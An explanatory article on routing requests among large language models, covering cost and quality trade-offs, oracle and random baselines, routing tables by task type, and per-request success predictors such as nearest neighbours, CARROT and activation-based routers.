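# Routing AI Requests Between Models: Task Types, Self-Triage and Where Routing Fails

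## What a model router does and how it is judged

A model router is software that decides which of several AI models answers a request. The models are usually large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A request, which papers on the subject usually call a "query", is one question or instruction from a user or a program. The usual aim is to come near the quality of the best available model at a lower price. Research on the problem dates from about 2023. By 2025 routers had reached the general public, most visibly in OpenAI's GPT-5. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits GPT-5 and other production systems with the recent surge of interest in routing.

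The most obvious reason to route requests is price. Companies charge for LLMs by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a million output tokens then cost $1.25 from Claude 3 Haiku and $75 from Claude 3 Opus, both from Anthropic. Sending a greeting or a unit conversion to Opus wastes nearly all of the money. Smaller models also tend to answer sooner and use less electricity, and *Doing More with Less*, a survey by Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues (2026), lists delay and energy alongside price among the things a router can try to reduce.

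Models also differ in skill, both overall and by task. Li and colleagues compared 20 small models of similar size and found that some led on mathematics and others on programming, but none led in every area. Skill can also vary within a single field. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, cite medical exam results for two older models. A version of GPT-4 did better on genetics and anatomy, while Med-PaLM 2, Google's specialised medical model, did better on professional and college medicine. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouter*, add personal taste to price and skill, since two users may prefer different models for the same question.

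### From request to answer

The models a router can choose from form its roster. In Ong and colleagues' main experiments, the roster had two members, GPT-4 as the strong, expensive model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak, cheap one. In one version of their system, the router turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts requests with similar meanings close together. A small statistical model uses these numbers to estimate the probability that GPT-4's answer would beat Mixtral's. Ong and colleagues fitted this model largely to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. If the probability is below a threshold that the operator has set in advance, the request goes to Mixtral. Otherwise it goes to GPT-4. Only the chosen model runs. If the operator raises the threshold, more requests go to Mixtral and the bill falls.

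Routing itself also costs money, but the most expensive of the four routers that Ong and colleagues built added at most 0.4% to the cost of generating answers with GPT-4.

With more than two models a single threshold no longer does, and the rule needs a more general form. Varangot-Reille and colleagues write it as choosing, for a request q, the model M with the highest value of

s(q, M) − λ · C(q, M)

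where s is the expected quality of the answer, C is the cost, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Say a cheap model has an 80% chance of answering correctly and a strong one 95%, and the strong one costs 0.9 cents more. An operator who values a right answer at 10 cents gains 1.5 cents in expected value from the strong model, so the extra 0.9 cents is worth paying. If the strong model's chance were only 85%, the gain would be half a cent and the cheap model would win. The arithmetic is trivial once the probabilities are there. Nearly all the difficulty of routing lies in getting them.

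Designers have tried many kinds of evidence for that estimate. Another survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), groups the evidence into the text of the request, facts about the models (price, speed, speciality), signals from an existing answer, and feedback that builds up over time. Routers can use the text in several ways. In *SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026), a model answers readable questions about the request, such as how much reasoning it requires and whether it calls for outside knowledge, and the router relies on those answers instead of an embedding.

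The evidence a router can use depends on when it chooses. In the Mongolia example, it chose before any model had answered. It had little to go on besides the request, but the user waited for only one model and the operator paid for only one. Most published methods work this way, according to Varangot-Reille and colleagues. A system can also let a cheap model answer first, inspect the answer and, if it looks doubtful, escalate by passing the request to a stronger model or to a person. This design, called a cascade, lets the system check actual output, but the operator sometimes pays for two answers.

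On longer tasks, a router can make several choices as the work proceeds. In *Router-R1* (2025), the router is a capable language model that alternates between reasoning and calling other models, and uses their replies in its next step. Feng and colleagues fit all of these designs into one scheme, in which the router has the request and any replies so far at each step, and either calls another model or stops. In this scheme, a router that chooses once, in advance, stops after a single call. In tests by Feng and colleagues, the extra rounds did not reliably help, and often added cost and redundant information.

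"Routing" also refers to a different process inside LLMs that have mixture-of-experts layers. In such a layer, a small gate scores several subnetworks, called "experts", and activates only a few for each input, so the model can grow without a matching increase in computation. The gate and experts are trained together, and the set of experts stays fixed afterwards. Nobody can add an expert from another company or update the gate when an expert becomes more expensive. A model router sits outside the models and selects among finished products, each with a price, a response time and occasional outages. Its operator can replace a model whenever a better one appears. Varangot-Reille and colleagues grant that both are, at a high level, ways of selecting a component, but they argue that equating them hides their different purposes and constraints. A single request can go through both kinds of routing.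 When Ong and colleagues' router picks Mixtral, which is a mixture-of-experts model, gates inside Mixtral then pick the experts.

### Keeping score

To test a router, researchers usually run every candidate model on every request in a test set and record whether each answer was right and how much it cost. They can then use these records to score any routing rule without running the models again.

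In an invented example, a roster holds a cheap model, at $1 per 1,000 requests, and a strong one, at $10. On a test of 100 requests, both models get the same 75 right. Only the cheap model gets another 5 right, only the strong one gets another 15 right, and both fail on the last 5. The cheap model therefore scores 80% and the strong one 90%, so the strong one is the best single model, meaning the one with the highest score over all requests.

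An oracle router is a hypothetical router whose model for each request is chosen with hindsight about which models answer correctly, taking the cheaper one whenever possible. It is the upper limit for any router. Here it sends the 15 requests that only the strong model can answer to the strong model, and the rest, including the 5 that neither model can answer, to the cheap model. It scores 95% and costs $2.35 per 1,000 requests, with 85% of requests at the low price and 15% at the high one.

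The random router, at the other end, picks between the two models by chance, in proportions set to match a given cost. To spend $2.35, it must also send 15% of requests to the strong model, but these are chosen at random. Out of every 15 requests it sends there, an average of 2.25 are ones that only the strong model gets right, and 0.75 are ones that only the cheap model gets right. The router therefore gets 1.5 more requests right than the cheap model alone, for a score of 81.5%.

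| Invented example | Share sent to the strong model | Cost per 1,000 requests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 0% | $1.00 | 80% |
| Random router | 15% | $2.35 | 81.5% |
| Oracle router | 15% | $2.35 | 95% |
| Strong model only | 100% | $10.00 | 90% |

The oracle and the random router spend the same amount and call the strong model equally often. The 13.5-point gap between them comes entirely from which requests they send to the strong model. Only 20 of the 100 requests affect this gap, because on the other 80 the models either both succeed or both fail.

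The routing gap is the difference in accuracy between the oracle and a baseline, so it means little unless the baseline is named. Here the gap to the best single model is 5 points. If the best real router scored 88%, the gap to that router would be 7 points.

Suppose a vendor offers a router for this roster that scores 84% at $5.50 per 1,000 requests. That is worse than assigning each request to one of the two models by a fair coin flip, which also costs $5.50 and scores 85%. The vendor could still truthfully advertise that the router keeps 93% of the strong model's accuracy and cuts the bill by 45%. Any mixture that includes the cheap model costs less than the strong model alone, so a lower bill doesn't show that the router is useful. Without a router, an operator can get any combination of cost and accuracy on the straight line between the two models by changing the odds of the coin flip.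 A router is useful only if its accuracy is above that line for the same cost.

Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024), in *RouterBench*, made this the test. They plotted each model by cost and quality and defined a "Zero router" that chooses between models at random, with the odds set to give the best expected quality for the cost. They considered a router useful only if it beat that mix. (Several of them worked at Martian, which sells a model router, so the tests also set a bar for their own product.) Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, use the same standard with two models. Li and colleagues' "random router" instead picks from the whole roster with equal odds, regardless of cost. That is a much lower bar if the roster has many weak models, and "better than random" can refer to either baseline.

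Beating the best single model in accuracy is harder still, since choosing among models at random cannot be expected to score above the best of them. The evidence conflicts on whether real routers can do it. Feng and colleagues report that learned routers performed 14.6% better, in relative terms, than the strongest fixed model. Li and colleagues found that several recent methods, and OpenRouter's commercial router, did not reliably beat the strongest fixed model. The two studies used different sets of models and different tasks, and a fixed model is easier to beat when the largest model in the set is mediocre, as it was in Feng and colleagues' study.

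Ong and colleagues reported that routing can cut costs "by over 2 times" without loss of quality. On MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions, their best router needed to send 13.4% of requests to GPT-4 to get halfway from Mixtral's score to GPT-4's. A random router, which is the right baseline, needed to send 49%, and dividing 49 by 13.4 gives a saving of 3.66 times. The same calculation gives 1.41 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and 1.49 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) notes that the headline claim describes the best of these results, not all of them. Halfway on MT Bench amounts to 95% of GPT-4's score, which implies that Mixtral alone reached about 89%.

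Many published savings are also not comparable with one another because they differ in what they include. *Adaptive Computation in the LLM Era* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, audited 15 systems and method families and found that they were inconsistent in how they handled the router's own calls, discarded answers, waiting time and the date of the price list.

### How high the ceiling really is

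In the invented example, each model either could or could not answer a request. A real LLM's answers vary by chance, so it may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. An oracle that credits any correct recorded answer therefore also credits answers that were correct by luck.

*What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) gives an extreme case in which ten models each have an independent 10% chance of answering a request correctly. At least one model succeeds 65% of the time, so a hindsight oracle scores 65%. A router that must commit to one model before seeing any answer can't do better than 10%. Using 30 recorded answers per question from each of 11 open models, Chen estimated this difference at 0.4 percentage points on GSM8K, 3.5 on a set of harder mathematics problems and 5.1 on graduate-level science questions, assuming that chance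 affects each model's answers independently. No router that picks one model in advance can close that part of the routing gap.

Fowler and colleagues, most of them at Martian, avoid the problem by defining the oracle by each model's *expected* success on a request. But expected success has to be estimated from a handful of tries, and the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too high. With ten tries per question, they found that this inflated the oracle's accuracy by up to 8.7%. After correcting for it, they still put the oracle at 88.8% on average over 16 benchmarks, compared with 82.4% for the best single model on each.

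The size of the gap also depends on whether the oracle picks a model for each dataset or for each request. In *Large Language Model Routing with Benchmark Datasets* (2023), Shnitzer, Ou and colleagues used an oracle that picked one model per dataset. It scored 77.3%, compared with 68.8% for the model with the best average score. Li and colleagues' oracle picks a model for each request. On their benchmark, according to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), it scores roughly twenty points above the best real router, while the best routers score only a few points above the best single model.

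### Five views of what to route on

Designers disagree about what a router should base its choice on, and some doubt that the choice deserves much effort. The simplest approach is task-type routing, in which the router sorts requests into categories such as coding, translation or medical questions and sends each category to a fixed model. Its defenders point out that models have specialities and that a request's category is easy to recognise.

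An easy and a hard coding question may belong with different models, so other routers use per-request prediction. Before any model answers, they estimate how likely each one is to answer that particular request correctly. In an early version, Shnitzer and colleagues trained one classifier per model on past successes and failures.

In self-triage, the model that receives a request decides whether to answer it or pass it on. The rationale is that the model may have information about its own limits that an outside classifier lacks. Self-triage depends on self-report, in which the model indicates its ability or confidence in words, as a number or through a choice.

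Supporters of cascades prefer to judge a model's actual answer rather than predict how well it will answer. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first and, as *RouteJudge* (2026) describes the approach, a stronger one steps in only when confidence is low or the first response looks insufficient.

Wang and colleagues at Fastino Labs argue that a roster of two or three well-chosen models captures most of the benefit routing can offer. Once an operator has such a roster, they say, even a router that sends harder requests to the stronger model does little better than a random router at the same cost.

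## The case for routing by type of task

Routing by type of task uses a table, short enough to fit on one page, that matches each category of task to a model. A classifier assigns each new request to a category. Supporters of this design think the category provides most of the useful information a router can get in advance.

One argument for routing by type of task is that the type is visible before any model has answered. Lee (2026) points out in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* that difficulty is not visible at that stage.

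A table is also easy to correct. If customers complain about translations, the operator tries another model and changes one entry, whereas a router that has learned from thousands of past results has no such entry. *Arch-Router* (Tran, Paracha and colleagues, 2025) adds that a table lets the user decide what counts as a good answer. A law firm might prefer one model's letters even though another model scores higher on exams, and it can write that preference into the table.

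Classifying a request takes little time. In *vLLM Semantic Router*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) put keyword matching at under a millisecond and neural classifiers at 10 to 120 milliseconds, while a long answer from an LLM can take many seconds.

Some routing rules have nothing to do with which model answers best. A hospital may have to keep patient data on its own machines, however good the cloud models are. In Liu and colleagues' example of a healthcare setup, sensitive requests can go only to models on the premises, and the software removes personal data and stores no answers for reuse. An auditor can check such a rule by reading it, but the rule works only if the classifier recognises which requests are sensitive.

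### From request to row

The operator starts by choosing the categories. Categories are useful when they separate requests that different models handle best. If one model is best at both French and Spanish translation, splitting the two adds a row without changing where requests go. Very fine categories also leave fewer test examples for each row. Tran and colleagues use two levels, a domain such as finance and an action such as summarising, so that a request too vague to match an action can still go to the model for its domain.

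The crudest classifiers look for keywords and might send any request containing "translate" to the translation model. Liu and colleagues' software can also compare three-letter fragments, so that it still recognises a misspelt keyword. Both methods would still send "How do I translate my savings into a pension?" to the translation model.

Embeddings handle differences in wording better. The operator supplies examples of each category, and the router picks the category whose examples are closest to the new request. A small language model can also classify the request by choosing from a list of categories. It is slower, so some designers use it only for doubtful cases. NetFoundry's *semantic routing* documents one such product, which typically uses the language model when the embeddings give an ambiguous result. The sample settings accept the model's choice only at a confidence of 0.7 or more.

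After that, the router looks up the model in the table, along with a backup in case the first choice is unavailable.

Some requests fit no category, so the table needs a default row for them. A strong general model is a safe default but an expensive one. If half of all requests go to the default, the operator is routing only the other half by type of task.

### Three routers and how they choose

Tran and colleagues at Katanemo Labs built Arch-Router, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. It takes the conversation so far and the operator's list of routes, each with a name and a plain-language description. It then outputs the name of one route, or "other" if no route fits or the user's request has already been dealt with. A separate table links each route to a model. The operator can add a route by describing it, or replace a model by editing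 the table, without retraining anything.

Tran and colleagues trained Arch-Router on about 43,000 examples from artificial conversations, many of which they deliberately made messy with sudden changes of subject and misleading routes. On four public datasets, Arch-Router scored 93.17% overall, just ahead of the much larger Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 92.79%. It chose the right route for 96% of single messages, but got every message right in only 88% of conversations. The test compared its choices with a key of correct routes, so it didn't measure whether the model at the end of a route gave a better answer than another model would have.

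Arch-Router reached the public in October 2025 through HuggingChat Omni, a chat service from the open-model host Hugging Face. Omni chose from more than 100 open models, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face launches Omni Chat, an AI router for open source models*. According to *Chat UI*, Hugging Face's guide to the underlying software, the software sent the latest messages to Arch-Router, showed the user the chosen route and model, and then displayed that model's answer as it arrived. If the model failed, the software tried the route's backup models. Requests labelled "other" went to a route for casual conversation by default. Operators could also have requests with images or external tools bypass Arch-Router and go to a designated model.

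By June 2026 the software no longer used Arch-Router. Hugging Face's *LLM Router*, the documentation for this feature, describes three fixed routes: images, external tools and everything else. In its sample settings, one model, Kimi-K2.6, handles both tool requests and everything else. The documentation gives no reason for the change, so the change isn't evidence that Arch-Router chose badly. An obvious attraction of the new categories is that software can check for an attached image without guessing what the user means.

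vLLM Semantic Router is open-source software for organisations that use several models, often some on their own machines and some rented from other companies. Liu and colleagues separate what the router detects from what it does about it. The software can detect 13 kinds of signal, including keywords, language, length, subject, the user's permissions and the presence of personal data. In LLM Semantic Router's *router implementation*, part of the project's technical documentation, a classifier with ten categories runs at the same time as detectors for personal data and for attempts to get round a model's safety rules.

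The operator then combines signals with AND, OR and NOT. For example, a rule might allow only on-premises models if the subject is medicine AND the text contains personal data. If several rules match, the software chooses between them by priority or by its confidence in each match. A rule can also produce a shortlist, from which a second method, such as a cascade or a learned predictor, picks the model. A company can therefore use categories to enforce its strict limits and leave the remaining choice to a more elaborate method.

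OpenRouter sells access to models from many companies through a single connection. Its earlier automatic router ran on technology from Not Diamond. OpenRouter's *Model Routing Powered by Wisdom of the Market* describes the replacement, introduced in August 2026. A classifier assigns each request to one of about 30 task types, such as code debugging or customer support. The router then looks up which models OpenRouter's customers spent the most on for that type over the past seven days. The customer picks one of five cost tiers, and the leading models in that tier become the first choice and the backups. A conversation stays with its model as long as that model remains among the leading candidates, which avoids some of the cost of having a new model process the whole conversation again.

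Spending is some evidence of quality, because people who pay for a model week after week presumably find it useful, and their work includes plenty that no benchmark covers. But they may also stay out of habit, or because they built an application around the model. An expensive model also needs fewer requests to reach the same share of spending, and price bands reduce this effect but don't remove it. OpenRouter's published tests compare the new router with the old one and not with a single fixed model, so they don't show how much the categories add.

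### How far a fixed table gets

Lee's study is the most direct test of the idea. It covers 14 models, from expensive ones such as Claude Opus 5 to very cheap ones such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, and seven types of task:

- general knowledge
- school mathematics
- following precise instructions
- extracting data from documents
- choosing a software tool
- recognising that no available tool fits
- competitive programming

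Lee used 14 questions of each type and asked each one in Korean, English and Hindi, for a total of 294 items. Every model answered every item, and automatic checks marked each answer right or wrong.

Lee then repeated the whole test with identical settings, including a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove most of the randomness from a model's output. Even so, 221 of the 4,116 model-item pairs (5.37%) changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Programming items accounted for 73 of these changes. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no changes, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32. A router that beats another by two or three questions in a single run may lead only because of such changes. For the main results, Lee therefore counted an item as correct for a model only if the model got it right both times.

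By that rule, Claude Opus 5 was the best single model, with 245 items correct. At least one other model got another 29 right, so an oracle router would score 274. No model got the remaining 20 right in both runs.

Assigning each task type to its best model raised the score from 245 to 266, a gain of 21 out of a possible 29. Also choosing separately for each language added 2 more. That left 6 items, 5 of them in programming, that a more sophisticated router could still gain. Lee had planned to consider building a learned router only if the oracle beat the best single model by at least five percentage points. The difference was almost ten, but Lee didn't build one after seeing how much of it the table had captured.

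The table Lee adopted gets 6 fewer items right than the best possible one, because Lee chose a cheaper model in some cells where the leading model was ahead by only one item and the lead didn't hold up in both runs. The adopted table gets 262 items right for $3.33, compared with 245 for $7.69 from Claude Opus 5.

| Task type | Korean | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
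| Mathematics | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Instructions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Data extraction | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Choosing a tool | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| No tool fits | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Programming | Claude Fable 5 | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.3 |

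This table is the complete router, so it is easy to spot that one cell, Korean programming, accounts for $2.92 of the $3.33 cost. That cell uses Claude Fable 5. Lee also calculated the result of sending all programming to Grok 4.3, which gets 259 items right for $0.51. The adopted table gets 3 more right, a difference too small to distinguish from variation between runs, and costs more than six times as much.

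The savings also look larger because the comparison is with Claude Opus 5. Compared with a cheap single model, routing still improves accuracy but doesn't save money. In Lee's results, Gemini 3.7 Flash alone gets 244 items right, one fewer than Opus, for $0.47. An operator who already uses Gemini would pay seven times as much for the adopted table. The cheaper version would cost only about four cents more than Gemini alone and get 15 more items right.

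It is uncertain how much of that accuracy would carry over to new questions, because Lee chose the models and scored the table on the same 294 items. With 14 candidates and only 14 items per cell, the top-scoring model may have been lucky. Suppose 14 equally good models each had an independent 85% chance on every item. Each would get 11.9 out of 14 right on average, but the best score among them would average about 13.8. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Holding back half the items for a fair test would have left only seven per cell for choosing the model. The gain of 21 from task type alone is more reliable because each of those choices rests on 42 items, although these are only 14 different questions, each in three languages.

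Each task type also comes from a single source, such as LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, for all the programming items. The table may therefore have matched models to datasets rather than to kinds of work, and Lee acknowledges that the two can't be separated in this study. A company whose programmers mostly repair old payroll software has little reason to trust the programming row. Because answers were marked automatically, the study leaves out work that needs a judge, such as essays and summaries. The programming problems date from early 2025, so some of the models may have been trained on them.

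### When a category is worth having

The invented example from the previous section shows where the gain comes from. Of its 100 requests, only the strong model could answer 15 and only the cheap one could answer 5. Now suppose that half of the requests are about coding, and that the successes divide like this:

| Invented example | Coding | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Only the strong model is right | 12 | 3 |
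| Only the cheap model is right | 1 | 4 |
| Both right or both wrong | 37 | 43 |

The table has two rows, one sending coding requests to the strong model and the other sending everything else to the cheap one. The router gets right the 75 requests that both models can answer, plus 12 coding requests and 4 others, for a score of 91%. It costs $5.50 per 1,000 requests. A random router scores 85% at that price, and the strong model alone scores 90% at $10 per 1,000.

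The gain from routing depends on an uneven split between the two categories. If the 15 tasks that only the strong model gets right and the 5 that only the cheap model gets right were each spread equally over both categories, then even with a perfect classifier the same table would score 85%, no better than routing at random.

### Where the table breaks down

Real classifiers make mistakes. If the router in the example mislabels one request in ten in each category, its score falls on average from 91% to 89.8%, at the same cost. Even this modest error rate puts it slightly below the strong model alone, which is the best single model. At two in ten, the router scores 88.6%, still well above chance.

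Some mistakes come from the categories rather than the classifier. Tran and colleagues give the example of an operator with one route for reviewing contract clauses and another for analysing legal documents. A question about a non-disclosure agreement fits both, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Other requests contain two jobs, such as "Translate this error log and fix the bug", which belongs under both translation and coding. A table that allows one label per request covers only one of them. The operator can add a row for the combination, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

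Routing is also harder in conversations, because the subject can change. A user may start by asking for a recipe and later ask for a spreadsheet formula. A router that labels only the opening message will miss the change, and one that labels each message separately may be unable to classify "now make it shorter". Arch-Router therefore receives the conversation history. On a dataset of conversations about everyday services, it failed most often on the first message, when it had the least context.

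Even correctly labeled requests of the same type can require very different amounts of work. In the example, the router sends all 50 coding requests to the strong model, although only 12 of them need it. The cheap model would have done equally well on 37 of the others and better on one. The oracle router costs $2.35 per 1,000 requests, less than half as much as routing by task type, largely because it can separate the requests that need the strong model from those that don't.

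LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* reports a test of the company's own router, whose default settings look for features such as code and explicit signs of reasoning. The router sent 97% of chat requests to the cheapest group of models and 97% of code requests to the middle group. Yet the cheap model was good enough for only 50% of the chat requests, compared with 90% of the reasoning problems with checkable answers. LiteLLM limits the finding to models from the same family, where the main question is whether the cheap one is good enough. Task categories are also least useful there, because the larger model in a family tends to be better at everything, so there are no specialities to route by.

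Tables also go out of date. A new model may be better than the current choice in several rows, but the operator won't find out without testing it. With Lee's method, adding or removing a model means checking all 21 cells again, because the choices depend on which cheaper alternatives exist. By Lee's count, price changes to just four models could alter up to 16 of the 21 choices. One of the four, Gemini 3.7 Flash, fills six cells, and its list price will double on 1 January 2027.

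OpenRouter's weekly rankings avoid this problem, since a popular new model can enter the table within days without anyone running a test. But the customer gives up some control, because a change in other customers' spending can move their requests to a different model from one week to the next, before anyone has tried that model on their work.

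## The case for predicting success on each request

A router that uses a table of task types sends "What is the capital of France?" and an obscure question about medieval tax law to the same model, because both are general knowledge. Almost any model can answer the first, so an expensive model may be worth its price only for the second. Per-request prediction is meant to tell the two apart by estimating each model's chance of answering the particular request correctly.

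In *LLM Router: Rethinking Routing with Prefill Activations* (2026), Varshney, Surla and colleagues at NVIDIA ran nine models on 14,469 requests from three benchmarks. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-OSS 20B, a much smaller open model. All nine were right on 52.5% of the requests and all nine were wrong on 12.8%, so on about two-thirds of the requests the most expensive model did no better than the cheapest. Good estimates of success on each request could save money by identifying these cases, which a task category can pick out only roughly.

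### Grading past answers

A predictor learns from requests that models have already answered. The most thorough training data includes every model's grade and cost on every request, and researchers also use it to test routers. Feng and colleagues automated the collection of this data for 18 models. Their software scores each answer in a way that suits the task, such as by running the code, and calculates the answer's cost from the number of tokens.

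Such collections get large. RouterBench, by Hu and colleagues, contains more than 405,000 recorded results, according to *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026). For *CARROT* (2025), Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues collected answers from 13 models to about 45,000 requests, nearly 600,000 in all. That was too many for a person to mark, so another LLM compared them with reference answers.

Some routers learn instead from comparisons, where someone picks the better of two answers. Ong and colleagues used 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and 120,000 artificial examples, according to *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025). Comparisons suit essays and advice, which have no answer key. But a vote shows only which answer someone preferred, and both answers may be wrong.

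A company with a running service has logs, but usually only one model answered each logged request. If the service sent its hardest requests to the strong model, that model will look worse in the logs than it is. Moslem and Kelleher describe a method by Tsiourvas and colleagues (2025) that statistically corrects for this bias, so a router can learn from the logs without every model being run on every request.

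### Ten similar requests

The simplest predictor looks up nearest neighbours. It turns a new request into an embedding, finds the past requests with the closest embeddings, and averages each model's results on them. Suppose that on the ten most similar past requests, the strong model got 9 right at $0.010 per request and the cheap model got 6 right at $0.001 per request. The predicted accuracies are then 0.90 and 0.60.

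The router then applies the usual rule, with accuracy as the measure of quality, and chooses the model with the highest value of

predicted accuracy − λ × predicted cost

*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule in this form, with cost in dollars. A correct answer is then worth 1/λ dollars to the operator, so if λ is 20 per dollar, a correct answer is worth 5 cents.

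| λ per dollar | Value of a right answer | Strong model | Cheap model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 cents | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58 | Strong |
| 50 | 2 cents | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 | Cheap |

The strong model costs 0.9 cents more and adds 30 percentage points of accuracy, so it is worth using when a right answer is worth more than 3 cents.

Ten requests are a small sample. If the strong model had got one fewer right and the cheap model one more, the scores at λ = 20 would have been 0.60 and 0.68, and the cheap model would have won. Using more neighbours gives a steadier average, but the extra ones resemble the new request less. Torti and colleagues averaged the results of 100 neighbours.

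The method is old by the standards of this field, but Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Routing Plateau* that it scored about as well as much more elaborate routers. It can also handle heavy traffic. Moslem and Kelleher describe a system, PORT, that speeds up the search by accepting approximate neighbours, then uses the first part of the traffic to set weights that keep each model within a token budget.

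### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns general patterns from the graded requests, so it doesn't have to search through them for each new request. An early example with two models was Hybrid LLM (Ding, Mallick and colleagues, 2024). *IPR* (2025) describes Hybrid LLM's predictor as a small language model based on BERT that sends easy requests to the smaller model and hard ones to the larger. According to Feng and colleagues, it does this by predicting the difference in quality between the two models' answers and comparing that difference with a threshold.

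*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* lists Hybrid LLM's results when it sent 40% of requests to the smaller of two models. Quality, as measured by the automatic text metric BARTScore, didn't fall when the models were Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, and fell by 2.9% when they were Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. These results are now dated. The first pair also made it easier to maintain quality, because two sizes of the same model tend to give similarly good answers.

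Ong and colleagues' RouteLLM, also from 2024, tried four ways to predict from human votes which model's answer would win. One gave more weight to votes on requests similar to the new one, like a nearest-neighbour router. Two were language models trained on the votes, a small BERT and the larger Llama 3 8B. The fourth used matrix factorisation, which gives each model and each request a list of numbers and combines the lists into a score for how well they match. Moslem and Kelleher report that matrix factorisation was competitive with the Llama predictor on MT Bench and was the most efficient of the four.

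### Borrowing from exams

Examiners have long used item response theory to separate how able a candidate is from how hard a question is. In a common form, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. IRT-Router, by Song and colleagues (2025), treats models as the candidates. According to Moslem and Kelleher, it learns each model's ability from a description of the model, and gets the difficulty and discrimination of a request from its embedding. It can then predict a model's chance on a request that no model has seen before.

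Suppose the strong model has an ability of 2, the cheap one has an ability of 0, and a is 1 for every request.

| Difficulty b | Strong model | Cheap model | Gain from the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (easy) | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| 1 (middling) | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 5 (very hard) | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

At the prices in the nearest-neighbour example and a λ of 20, the strong model has to add at least 18 points to be worth using. The router would therefore send it only the middling request. The very hard request goes to the cheap model because neither model is likely to succeed on it, so the strong model would add fewer than 18 points.

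One ability score per model is a crude summary. Because *a* is the same for every model on a given request, the formula predicts that the model with the higher θ is more likely to succeed on every request. It cannot represent a model that is weaker overall but better at French law. Versions with several ability scores per model can. Varshney and colleagues tried item-response predictors of both kinds and found no improvement distinguishable from noise.

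### Predicting the bill

The price list gives the cost per token, but nobody knows how many tokens an answer will take until the model has finished. A 6,000-token answer from a model priced at $2 per million tokens costs 1.2 cents, while an 800-token answer from a model priced at $10 per million costs 0.8 cents. A router that compares only list prices would wrongly treat the first model as cheaper.

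CARROT, a router by Somerstep and colleagues, predicts each model's accuracy and cost separately for every request. On their own dataset, SPROUT, it predicts token counts and converts them into dollars using the price list. They built one version with nearest neighbours and another with RoBERTa, a small language model. CARROT applies the trade-off between accuracy and cost only in the last step, so an operator can change it without retraining.

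On SPROUT, CARROT matched or beat GPT-4o on each benchmark compared, at 30% of its cost. On RouterBench, it came close to GPT-4's accuracy at half the cost but did not significantly exceed it. It also did much better there than RouteLLM's methods. Somerstep and colleagues attribute that advantage to CARROT having 11 models to choose from, while the RouteLLM versions had only two. The comparison therefore doesn't show that CARROT's predictions were more accurate.

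They also proved that, under certain assumptions, no method can learn to route at a faster rate as the number of graded requests grows. Even the best possible rate may be slow, though. In their analysis, the error in the predictions shrinks in proportion to

n^(−γ / (2γ + d))

where n is the number of graded requests, d is the number of dimensions used to describe a request, and γ measures how smoothly accuracy changes from one request to similar ones. With γ = 1 and d = 10, halving the error takes 4,096 times as many graded requests. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more. Real requests may vary along far fewer, which would explain why routers work with the data they have, but the formula gives little hope that simply collecting more will perfect them.

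### Reading activations during the prompt

Embeddings group requests by meaning, but two questions about the same theorem can differ greatly in difficulty. Varshney and colleagues looked for a better signal inside an LLM. Before an LLM writes anything, it processes the prompt in a stage called prefill. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called its activations. The last token's activations can draw on everything before it, so the router can use them as a summary of the request.

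The LLM that supplies the activations, called the encoder, doesn't have to be on the roster. The router can therefore cover closed models such as Claude, whose activations customers can't see. An open model can process the prompt without generating an answer, and the router uses the open model's activations to predict how well the closed models will do.

The router gets from activations to a choice in several steps:

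1. While building the router, its designers compare layers of the encoder. They favour the one where the activations for requests that a model gets right are furthest from those for requests it gets wrong, relative to the spread within each group.
2. They compress the activations to between 50 and 300 numbers for each model on the roster.
3. A small neural network, SharedTrunkNet, turns these numbers into a probability of success for every model at once. The router averages the predictions of five separately trained copies.
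4. The router weighs each probability against an estimated cost, based on the length of the prompt and the median length of that model's past answers.

In this design, λ runs from 0 to 1 and a higher value gives more weight to accuracy, so it isn't comparable with the λ per dollar used above. The cost estimate is cruder than CARROT's because it uses the same answer length for every request to a given model.

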